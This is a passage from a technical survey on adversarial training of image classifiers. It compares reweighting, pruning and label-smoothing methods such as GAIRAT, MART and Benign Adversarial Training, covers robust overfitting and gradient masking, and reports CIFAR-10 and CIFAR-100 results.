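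Ordinary training has little reason to fix errors on a few examples. Suppose that 5 of 50,000 training images show an unusual kind of cat, and that the network gives each a 1% probability of being a cat. Each has a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, so together they add only 0.00046 to the average loss. Reducing the loss on every other image by 0.001 would lower the average twice as much. Reweighting replaces the plain average with

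w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and the weights add up to 1. If each unusual cat counts 100 times as much as an ordinary image, the five cats' share of the total weight rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

Statisticians use importance weighting when inputs come from a density p but the developer cares about the average loss under another density q. Multiplying each loss by q(x)/p(x) gives the right average, but only if p is above zero wherever q is. Weights only rescale losses already in the sum, so they can't make up for a kind of image that the sample lacks. In adversarial training, the attack supplies the perturbed images and the weights determine how much each one counts.

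### Rare points, boundary points and rare classes

Researchers have given more weight to rare points, points near the decision boundary, and rare classes. A rare point has few similar examples in the training sample. A point near the decision boundary needs only a small perturbation to change its predicted label, however many similar images the sample contains. A rare class has few examples with its label, so developers can identify it by counting.

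CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class, but its classes differ widely in robustness. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements in which an ordinarily trained network labelled about 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 17% on cats and 59% on ships. Cats are not a rare class, but they look a lot like dogs. Rare subpopulations within the class may still contribute to their low robustness.

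Most of the methods in this section give more weight to points near the boundary without estimating the density around each example. They therefore test the low-density explanation only to the extent that vulnerable images are also rare. The blind-spot study provides some evidence that they are, but does not establish it.

### Counting the steps of an attack

The best-known method is GAIRAT, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They noticed that networks large enough to fit every ordinary training image rarely reached zero error on the adversarial versions within 100 epochs (passes through the training set). They argued that if a network has too little capacity for adversarial training, that capacity should be used for the examples that determine where the decision boundary lies.

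During training, more and more images become hard to attack, so they dominate the average loss. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the images that are still easy to attack "rare attackable data". These images are rare in the sense that they make up a small share of the training set at that stage, and they may well come from densely sampled regions.

GAIRAT changes each training step as follows:

1. Attack the image x with K steps of PGD (usually 10).
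2. Count the steps at whose start the network still gives the correct label. This count is κ. It is 0 if the network gets the unperturbed image wrong, and 10 if the label is still correct at the start of the last step.
3. Turn κ into a weight: ω = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2.
4. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.
5. Multiply the loss on each attacked image by its weight, and update the network to reduce the total.

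The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so ω is always between 0 and 1. The constant λ shifts the point at which the weight drops, and a very large λ gives every image the same weight. With λ = −1 and K = 10, the weights are:

| κ | Value inside tanh | Weight ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.119 |
| 10 | −6 | 0.000006 |

Suppose a batch of 128 images has 20 with κ = 0, 8 with κ = 5 and 100 with κ = 10. After normalisation, the 20 most vulnerable images together have about 95% of the weight, and the 100 least vulnerable have 0.003%, compared with 78% in an unweighted average. GAIRAT therefore almost removes those 100 images from training once its burn-in period ends. During burn-in, all images have equal weight, because κ means little until the network has learned something.

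On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised the robust accuracy of a wide network under 20-step PGD from 46.73% to 53.76%, while standard accuracy fell only from 86.62% to 85.49%. The method also reduced robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness late in adversarial training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose the tanh formula heuristically. They also tried a gentler function, 1 − κ/(K + 1), which still gives an image with κ = 10 a weight of 0.09, but preferred tanh because it gave higher accuracy under PGD.

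"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" acknowledges that accuracy fell to around 40% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, both for its own method, GAIRAT, and for ordinary adversarial training. It attributes the drop to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing.

### Scaled logits and gradient masking

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that the gain depended on how they ran PGD. A network's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by dividing each exp(zₖ) by the sum of all the exponentials. Multiplying every logit by 10 doesn't change the label the network predicts, but it changes the loss and therefore the direction in which PGD moves.

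Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits by 10 while creating the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone, because the version with a reported 59% accuracy under AutoAttack had also used extra images with machine-made labels. With this scaling, GAIRAT's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 53.76% to 43.89%, below the 46.73% of ordinary adversarial training. Scaling the logits made the attack weaker against an ordinary adversarially trained network.

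This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradient becomes less useful to an attacker but its errors are no farther from the images. PGD then misses errors within the budget, so the network looks more robust than it is. The same problem had affected PixelDefend.

The arithmetic of the loss shows how scaling can help. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss −ln p_y with respect to the image is

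the sum over all wrong classes k of pₖ · (∇zₖ − ∇z_y),

where y is the correct class and ∇z is the direction in which a logit rises fastest. Each term pushes the image towards one wrong class, in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose that the logits for a cat picture are 1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0 for each of the eight other classes. Dog then has only 22% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so most of the push is towards classes that the attack is unlikely to reach. After multiplying by 10, dog has 99.7%, and the attack heads straight for the nearest error. The size of the gradient hardly matters unless it vanishes numerically, because PGD uses only its sign.

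Multiplying the logits helped, which suggests that GAIRAT networks spread probability thinly across the classes. GAIRAT's weights are a plausible cause. Ordinary adversarial training keeps increasing the network's confidence on images it already classifies correctly under attack. GAIRAT gives these images almost no weight, so it does little to encourage large differences between the logits for each image. Hitaj and colleagues also attribute the masking to the way GAIRAT favours some images over others, but no experiment has isolated this mechanism.

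Standard checks can miss the problem. Running PGD for 200 small steps, for example, hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores and no gradients, gave a better clue. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues tested GAIRAT on a wide network and found 57.09% accuracy under 100-step PGD, which has full access to the network, but 51.97% under Square Attack. An attack with less information should not lower accuracy more. Ordinary adversarial training showed the expected order, with 54.45% under PGD and 60.12% under Square Attack.

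### Weighting by the network's probabilities

MART, which came out shortly before GAIRAT, uses the network's own probabilities to choose which examples to emphasise. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), Wang, Zou and colleagues adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 network. It labelled 87% of its unperturbed training images correctly. They then retrained it several times, treating the misclassified 13% differently each time, and compared the results with those from treating an equal number of correctly classified images the same way.

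Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during training drastically reduced robust accuracy on test images, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed reduced it only slightly. Perturbing the misclassified images with a weak one-step attack gave about the same robust accuracy as using PGD. Adding a penalty for predictions that changed under attack also improved robustness, and the gain was larger when the penalty was applied to the misclassified images than to the others.

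MART builds this finding into its loss for an image x and its attacked copy x′:

−ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − the highest wrong-class probability for x′) + c · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x)).

The first two terms reward the correct label on the attacked image and penalise confidence in the most probable wrong one. The K-L divergence in the third term measures how much the attack changes the network's probabilities, and c is a constant. The weight, 1 − p_y(x), is 0.8 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 20%, and 0.05 if it gives it 95%. The weight applies only to the third term, so every image still contributes the first two in full.

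A year later, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, criticised GAIRAT's step count. With 10 attack steps, κ can take only 11 values, and it depends on the path of the attack. For one image, ordinary PGD had not fooled the network after 50 steps, while a version with momentum and a better choice of step size needed about 15. GAIRAT would treat such an image as safe. They replaced κ with a probabilistic margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. The margin runs from −1 for a confident mistake to 1 for a confident correct answer, and is 0 on the boundary. The weight is

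sigmoid(−γ(margin − β)),

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), γ sets how steeply the weight falls and β sets where it falls.

They call the method MAIL and added it to both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. For ordinary adversarial training, they used γ = 10 and β = −0.5. An attacked image with a margin of −1 then gets a weight of 0.99 and one exactly on the boundary gets 0.007, so most of the weight goes to images that the network confidently gets wrong under attack. For TRADES, they used γ = 2 and β = 0, which gives weights of 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12 for margins of −1, 0 and 1. These weights apply only to the penalty for changing the prediction, and every unperturbed image still counts fully in the rest of the loss.

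The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a medium-sized network.

| Training | Standard accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL with adversarial training | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| MART | 82.28% | 53.50% | 48.40% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

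GAIRAT raised accuracy under PGD by about 6 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by more than 11. Steep margin weights also raised accuracy under PGD by about 6 points, but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack. The gentle weights on TRADES raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points, a gain that held under AutoAttack, but lowered standard accuracy by about 2 points. On a wider network, the robust gain shrank to 0.5 points.

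### Gentler weights and AutoAttack

Most later methods limit how far a weight can fall. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. The 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were also not the 10,000 most vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's attack, so weights based on one attack neglect many images that are vulnerable to another.

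The method attacks each image in both ways and weights the two attacked copies separately. The weight for a PGD copy is 2√(1 − p) before normalisation across the batch, where p is the probability of the correct class. This weight is about 1.67 for p = 0.3 and 0.63 for p = 0.9, a much smaller difference than in GAIRAT. If an image's weights add up to less than 0.1, the unperturbed image gets enough weight to bring the total to 0.1.

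Gao and colleagues' method scored 48.60% under AutoAttack, against 48.57% for ordinary adversarial training and 32.57% for GAIRAT. It thus recovered the robustness lost with GAIRAT, but weighting brought no benefit over treating every image alike. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, their method scored 47.65% and unweighted training 47.84%.

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues weight each training example by the product of two measures of vulnerability, plus a constant that keeps every weight above a minimum. The first measure is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the unperturbed image. The second is the K-L divergence between the network's predictions before and after the attack. Using only the first measure raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 51.58% to 54.50% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.92% to 45.48%, a milder version of GAIRAT's failure. Using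 the full weight gave 48.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding it to TRADES, with a much higher minimum, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.32% to 51.03%.

Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, argued that all these formulas are guesses about which images matter. In their method, a second, very small network learns to set each image's weight from a list of margins, one for each class, because an attack often moves an image into a class other than the closest one. Each round begins with a trial training step using the current weights, followed by a measurement of the robust loss on a separate set of validation images. The method then adjusts the small network to reduce that loss and takes the real step with the new weights. They report gains on CIFAR-10 of up to 5 points in robust accuracy and up to 6 in standard accuracy over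 TRADES and earlier reweighting methods.

It is also possible to leave the weights alone and change the perturbation budget of each image. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) uses the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, go further and give the largest budgets to the most robust images. They argue that a fixed budget raises the loss much less on such images than on vulnerable ones, so training gains little from them. For ordinary adversarial training, they set the budget to

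8 · exp(0.58 × margin),

which is about 14 for a confident correct answer, 8 on the boundary and 4.5 for a confident mistake. To let the network adapt, they train with a budget of 4 for the first 80 epochs.

This table compares the methods with their unweighted versions under AutoAttack, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weighted attacks per image (Gao and colleagues) | 48.57% | 48.60% |
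| Vulnerability weights on adversarial training (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues) | 47.92% | 48.21% |
| Vulnerability weights on TRADES (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues) | 48.32% | 51.03% |
| Margin-based budgets on adversarial training (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian) | 47.95% | 49.96% |
| Margin-based budgets on TRADES (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian) | 48.96% | 50.73% |

On a wider network, the margin-based budgets raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.92% to 54.16% and slightly raised standard accuracy. In the same comparison, AutoAttack accuracy was 44.52% for *MMA Training* and 42.29% for GAIRAT.

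Gains of 2 or 3 points need cautious interpretation because the baseline varies between papers. Ordinary adversarial training of ResNet-18 scored 44.90% under AutoAttack in Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiments and 48.57% in Gao and colleagues', a difference larger than any gain in the table. MART beat its baseline by 3.5 points in Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiments but was 0.3 points behind it in Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues'. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows that well-known methods differ in basic settings such as weight decay and the starting point of the attack. It also cites evidence that stopping adversarial training early can match the gains of almost all earlier improvements, including TRADES.

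The methods that gave hard examples the most weight did worst under AutoAttack, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial vulnerability comes mainly from giving those examples too little weight. Modest extra weight helped TRADES a little and ordinary adversarial training hardly at all. Larger perturbations of robust images brought similar gains, though such images are unlikely to be in thinly sampled regions. Other researchers have argued for giving hard examples less weight.

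### Rare classes

Real collections of photographs often have a long tail of classes with few images. Suppose a common class has 5,000 training images and a rare one has 100. Weighting each image by the inverse of its class size makes each rare image count 50 times as much as a common one, so both classes have the same total weight.

*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined adversarial training with existing remedies for class imbalance. Imbalance lowered both standard and robust accuracy. Standard accuracy was relatively easy to recover, but some apparent gains in robust accuracy vanished under stronger attacks, as GAIRAT's did. Boundary error, which comes from images that the network gets wrong only under attack, limited robustness.

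The difference makes sense because robustness can require more examples than accuracy does. A class weight moves the decision boundary away from the rare class, which corrects many unperturbed images. But counting each of the 100 images 50 times adds no new information about how that class varies, just as repeating an example did not help in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model.

Wu and colleagues' own method therefore relies less on weighting the training examples. Its final layer ignores the size of the features and class weight vectors, because size tends to favour common classes. The method also requires a larger margin for rare classes during training and shifts the decision boundary in their favour at test time.

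### Why weights can lose their effect

A weight matters only while the weighted example still has a noticeable loss. Suppose that the loss on example i is exp(−mᵢ), where mᵢ is its margin, here meaning how far the score is on the correct side of the boundary. Then

wᵢ · exp(−mᵢ) = exp(−(mᵢ − ln wᵢ)),

so a weight of 100 has the same effect as requiring an extra margin of ln 100 ≈ 4.6. If the model can fit all the training data, it can keep reducing the loss by making every score larger. The extra 4.6 then becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total margin.

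Consider two training examples on a line, one from a rare class at x = 1 and one from a common class at x = −1. The model's score is ax + b, and it chooses the rare class if the score is positive. With a weight of 100 on the rare example, the best b for any a is (ln 100)/2 ≈ 2.3, which puts the boundary at −2.3/a. When a = 5, this is −0.46, so the rare class gets most of the space between the examples. When a = 50, the boundary is at −0.046. As a grows without limit, the boundary approaches 0, where it would be without weights.

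In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether deep networks behave in the same way. Importance weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but the effect faded over successive epochs. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights inside the network, restored part of the effect. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer, but dropout did not. In the example above, a penalty on *a* would stop it from growing, so the boundary would stay shifted towards the common class.

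This limit applies less directly to adversarial training, because networks find attacked images much harder to fit. GAIRAT's weights change at every step and take effect only late in training, when the network still gets many attacked images wrong. But Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network eventually classified every training image correctly even under attack, and at that point there would be little left for weights to correct.

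Group-wise worst-case training sets the weights by a different rule. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the highest average loss of any group:

min over θ of max over groups g of the average loss in g.

The training algorithm increases the weight of groups whose loss is currently high, and reduces it once their loss falls. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied this method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In one of their datasets, most pictures of waterbirds have a water background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can achieve high average accuracy by using the background to classify the birds, but fail on waterbirds photographed on land.

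Worst-case training made little difference when the networks fitted all the training data, because the training loss was close to zero in every group, including the ones that did badly on test images. With a stronger L2 penalty or earlier stopping, the networks no longer fitted all the training data, and the method raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

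These gains are in accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and achieving them requires developers to know the groups in advance. Developers cannot list the rare groups that Feldman's theory describes. Even if they could, a network that had memorised a group's only training example could have a low loss on that example and still do badly on the rest of the group.

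## Training experiments that remove, soften or add points

Several groups of researchers remove hard or atypical images from adversarial training, give them less weight, or soften their labels so that the network does not have to fit them exactly. This is the opposite of giving hard or vulnerable images more weight. Other groups add new images. Much of this work began with the puzzling finding that adversarial training makes a network less robust if it goes on too long.

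### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described how, as adversarial training continues, a network can become less robust on test images while it gets steadily better at resisting attacks on its training images. Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, followed their settings and trained a small network for 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy on test images under PGD peaked at 52.81% and fell to 45.30% by the last epoch, while standard accuracy fell only from 85.30% to 84.61%. Robust accuracy fell from 27.09% to 21.97% on CIFAR-100, and from 54.51% to 45.39% on SVHN.

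The decline starts soon after the training program first cuts the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network's parameters. Training on unmodified images shows no comparable drop. Rice and colleagues recommended early stopping, which means setting aside some validation images and keeping the version of the network that best resists attacks on them. Early stopping avoids most of the decline but does not explain why it happens.

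Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced robust overfitting to hard training images. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack over all epochs, then trained networks on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random images. Adversarial training caused robust overfitting on the random images but not on the easiest. On the hardest images, adversarial training failed almost completely, although ordinary training still produced a usable classifier.

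*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* gives figures for a similar experiment. Lee and colleagues measured each image's difficulty by counting how often a network mislabelled the unmodified image during training.

| 10,000 training images | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
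| Easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Random guessing scores 10%, so the hardest images taught the network nothing about robustness that carried over to new images.

When Liu and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images, the network fitted the easy images first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard images while robust error on the test set rose. Lee and colleagues found that training accuracy on easy images did not change after the learning rate cut, so the late change was largely confined to hard images.

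Liu and colleagues also proved that training on hard examples hurts a linear classifier. In their model, the inputs of the two classes lie around points in opposite directions from the centre, each at distance r, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. When r is small, the classes are close together and the examples are hard. A classifier trained only on such examples learns a direction less well aligned with the true one. If g is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true directions, the robust error on test inputs at distance r is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds rg − ε.

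For r = 3, a classifier with g = 0.9 misclassifies 0.3% of unmodified inputs, and one with g = 0.6 misclassifies 3.6%. An attack with ε = 1 raises the error rates to 4.5% and 21%, which widens the gap from about 3 percentage points to about 17. The theorem defines "hard" by the distance between the classes, and the result holds whether hard inputs are rare or common.

### Atypical examples

Liu and colleagues chose images by loss, but *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, which measures how much training on an image raises a network's chance of labelling it correctly. The paper calls a CIFAR-100 training image atypical if its score is above 0.15, as it is for about 40% of the set. It calls a test image atypical if a single atypical training image raises the network's chance of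 labelling that test image correctly by more than 0.15.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 and a wider network were adversarially trained for 200 epochs. By the end, both classified nearly all atypical training images correctly. Under attack, the ResNet-18 still classified about 80% of them correctly, and the wider network nearly all. On atypical test images, standard accuracy rose gradually to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout training. Fitting rare examples therefore helped the networks recognise similar images, as Feldman's theory predicts, but hardly helped them resist attacks on those images.

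Xu and colleagues explain this using Schmidt and colleagues' finding that training a robust model can take many more examples than training an accurate one. A rare subpopulation with one or two training images is like a tiny dataset, with enough images for a model to learn the label but too few for it to learn robustness.

Atypical images also made adversarially trained networks worse on typical ones. Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on all the typical images (those with a score below 0.02) together with none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. Without atypical images, the network had 92% standard and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. With all of them, it had 85% and 44%. Atypical images did no such harm in ordinary training. The damage appeared after epoch 100, when the network began to fit more atypical images, so it is at least partly the same effect as robust overfitting.

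Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to atypical images that look like members of another class. For example, one atypical plate in CIFAR-100 looks very much like an apple. A network that learns to classify this image, and everything within the attack budget around it, as a plate may misclassify real apples. They support this explanation by measuring the similarity between the network's hidden representations of different classes. They report that a "cosine distance" between classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as they added atypical images, and read this as the classes moving together. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, where a lower value means that the classes are farther apart, so the measurement is hard to interpret.

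### Benign Adversarial Training

Xu and colleagues then designed Benign Adversarial Training, which is meant to keep the useful atypical images and suppress the harmful ones. It reduces an image's weight only if the image is atypical and the network mislabels its attacked copy. The weight is then exp(−αq), where q is the network's probability for the most likely wrong class and α sets how fast the weight falls. If the network gives the attacked plate an 80% probability of being an apple, the plate's weight is 0.45 with α = 1 and 0.20 with α = 2. All other images keep a weight of 1. A second loss term pulls together the hidden representations of typical images from the same class and pushes different classes apart.

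The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with robust accuracy measured under PGD. The first row shows adversarial training stopped when robust accuracy was highest, and the second shows it when standard accuracy was highest, in the last epochs.

| Training | Standard, all images | Standard, typical | Standard, atypical | Robust, all images | Robust, typical | Robust, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
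| Adversarial, most robust point | 56.9% | 90.6% | 29.5% | 27.4% | 59.0% | 7.7% |
| Adversarial, most accurate point | 57.8% | 88.3% | 40.1% | 21.9% | 51.0% | 8.3% |
| TRADES | 56.6% | 88.9% | 37.3% | 26.9% | 57.1% | 10.9% |
| MART | 51.8% | 85.3% | 25.3% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 10.1% |
| GAIRAT | 58.2% | 90.6% | 31.6% | 27.8% | 60.7% | 8.2% |
| Benign Adversarial Training, α = 1 | 59.5% | 92.3% | 36.3% | 27.3% | 58.8% | 8.7% |

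Compared with early stopping, the new method raised standard accuracy by 2.6 points and left robust accuracy unchanged. It lets a network fit more atypical images without losing robustness elsewhere. However, it needs memorisation scores, which Feldman and Zhang could estimate only by training thousands of networks.

The last column matters most for the low-density explanation. GAIRAT gives vulnerable images far more weight and Benign Adversarial Training gives some of them less, yet robust accuracy on atypical test images stayed between 7.7% and 10.9% for every method in the table. Correctly labelled atypical images were also much easier to attack than correctly labelled typical ones. In the second row, 21% of them were still labelled correctly under attack, compared with 58% of the typical ones.

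This comparison exaggerates the effect of rarity, because Xu and colleagues excluded images that ordinary networks get right less than 80% of the time from the typical test set, so the typical images are easy as well as common. The training schedule also matters. The network in the second row, trained on all the images for 160 epochs, had 51.0% robust accuracy on typical test images, against 44% for the one trained for 200 epochs. This difference is nearly as large as the harm that Xu and colleagues attribute to atypical images.

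### Weights that favour common patterns

Zhang, Hong and Zhao reduce the influence of atypical images without using memorisation scores. During training, their method keeps 2,048 reference points in the network's last hidden layer, which move towards the patterns that occur most often. If an image's representation is at distance d from the nearest reference point, its attacked copy gets a weight of exp(−d/10) and the unmodified image gets exp(d/10). At d = 5, the weights are 0.61 and 1.65. An unusual image therefore has more influence on learning the correct label and less on learning to resist attacks, which fits the pattern Xu and colleagues found.

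On a wide network for CIFAR-10, these weights raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES from 53.00% to 55.60% and its standard accuracy from 84.37% to 85.07%. In the same experiments, GAIRAT's weights lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES to 48.71%. The new weights also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 52.51% to 53.92%, but that comparison is less controlled, because the weighted version trains partly on unmodified images and the baseline does not. The method largely removed robust overfitting. The small CIFAR-10 network that had dropped to 45.30% under PGD by the last epoch scored 54.61% with the weights.

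Distance in a hidden layer comes closer to measuring sample density than most reweighting methods do. However, the method updates its reference points using only images that the network currently misclassifies, so an image near a reference point resembles a common kind of mistake, which may not be a common kind of image.

### Pruning and softer labels

Lee and colleagues suggest why attacks make hard images so troublesome. In a linear model, an image's influence on the parameters is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class. Suppose a hard image has a score of 1 and an easy one has a score of 5. If an attack lowers both scores by 1, the hard image's influence rises from 0.27 to 0.50, while the easy image's rises only from 0.007 to 0.018. Adversarial training therefore already emphasises hard images, even when the images are not explicitly weighted.

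Lee and colleagues prove their main theorem for a toy distribution similar to the one by Tsipras and colleagues. Normal examples have one robust feature and many weak ones. Hard examples have a "memorisation feature" in place of the robust one. This feature looks strong and reliable in the training set but is weak in new data. They prove that adding hard examples to the training set lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard inputs, and that it lowers standard accuracy on normal inputs but raises it on hard ones.

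The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumption that hard examples contain nothing a classifier could use to learn robustness. The result also depends on the constant b that the classifier adds to its score. Adding hard examples shrinks the weight on the robust feature. If b is zero, which would suit two symmetric classes, this only rescales the scores of normal inputs, so none of their labels change.

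The experiments are more persuasive. Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 or 5,000 images late in training, and also tried label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% cat with, for example, 85% cat and spreads the remaining 15% over the other classes. In their difficulty-proportional version, the easiest image keeps a target of 100% and the hardest gets the lowest target, λ. If λ were 70%, an image halfway up the difficulty scale would get 85%. The table shows results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under a faster variant of AutoAttack.

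| Change to training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Remove the 10,000 easiest images | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Remove the 10,000 hardest images | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Remove the 5,000 hardest images | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Same label smoothing for every image | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Difficulty-proportional label smoothing | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Discarding the hardest fifth of the training set raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, but discarding more lowered it again. Softening the labels raised robust accuracy further and barely reduced standard accuracy. Its advantage over other remedies for robust overfitting is small. In that comparison it reached 53.98% robust accuracy, against 53.49% for a method that averages network weights and learns from softened predictions.

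The benefit of pruning depends on the attack budget. Removing the 5,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a budget of 8 and 0.7 points at a budget of 4, but lowered it by 0.3 points at a budget of 2. This would be expected if the harm comes from having to fit a large ball around each hard image. When Lee and colleagues instead gave these images random labels, robust accuracy was about the same as with the correct labels. The correct labels therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness, although they did improve standard accuracy.

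### Hard examples and rare examples

These studies rank images by memorisation, loss, mistakes during training or distance from reference points, and none estimates the density of the data distribution around an image. The rankings probably overlap a good deal. In their survey of memorisation, Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 between ranking images by a network's mistakes during training, as Lee and colleagues do, and ranking them by testing networks trained without the image.

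A network can fail on an unseen image because the image has no close neighbours in the training set, looks like another class, or has the wrong label. Liu and colleagues found that the hardest images were very diverse and that some were ambiguous or mislabelled. The remedy for an unusual but clear picture of a bird is more pictures like it, while the remedy for an ambiguous smudge is a less confident label. The experiments on hard images don't separate these cases, so they can't show how rare, clear images affect a network.

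The low-density explanation fits these results better if models fail in rare regions because they have too little information there, rather than too little training weight. A shortage of weight might seem to predict the opposite of these results. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, one example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness. Atypical test images show a roughly similar gap, with 40% standard accuracy and 10% robust accuracy, and neither more nor less weight changed the robust figure much.

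That doesn't account for the damage to common images, because in the Gaussian model one group cannot harm another. Xu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that a network that has to be robust around one isolated example extends the example's label into space where other classes are more likely. Additional examples would show where that label should stop. Liu and colleagues also found that adding progressively harder images to the training set improved robustness if they stopped training early. Hard images are therefore useful, and the harm comes from fitting them completely.

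### Raising density in the hidden layer

If the problem is too few examples in each region, one option is to pack the existing examples closer together. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that the training loss determines where the network places the training images in its last hidden layer, even though the images themselves are fixed in pixel space. They defined sample density in that layer as the number of training images in a small region divided by the region's volume, and hoped that denser regions would contain enough examples for robust learning.

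The usual loss does little to produce such regions. It depends only on the differences between the scores of the classes, so a network can keep lowering it by moving the representations outwards, which spreads them thinly. Pang and colleagues replaced it with

½ ‖z − μ_y‖²,

where z is the hidden representation of an image and μ_y is a fixed centre for its class. They choose the centres before training so that they are as far apart as possible. Under this loss, images gather around their centre, and the density near an image with loss C grows in proportion to 1/C^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of hidden units. With 64 units, halving the loss multiplies the density by about 3 billion, other things being equal.

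A CIFAR-10 network trained with the new loss but without adversarial training had 92.7% standard accuracy and 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 3.6% under PGD for the usual loss. The attack targeted the new loss directly. Adding the new loss to one form of adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack from 47.8% to 53.5%.

Some of the researchers' own measurements gave reason to doubt that the network trained without adversarial examples was robust. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled it with an average perturbation of length 0.17, but needed 0.63 to 0.68 against adversarial training with the usual loss. A budget of 8 per colour value allows a length of up to 1.74. The network's accuracy under a gradient-free attack fell from 57% to 41% and then 37% as the attack sampled more points at each step.

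In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry circumvented this defence and 12 others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, using attacks designed for each one. Le Lan and Dinh's point that density depends on the coordinates helps explain the failure. A network can squeeze the representations of its training images into a tiny region without learning anything about the altered images around them, and an attacker can look for an altered image whose representation falls outside that region.

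### Unlabelled photographs

Adding images supplies new information. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues introduced robust self-training, which uses extra unlabelled photographs. In Zhang, Hong and Zhao's experiments, a wide network trained this way reached 59.41% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.67% standard accuracy. A somewhat larger network trained adversarially without the extra images reached 52.51% and 86.07%. The extra data therefore improved both measures, whereas reweighting seldom improves both by much.

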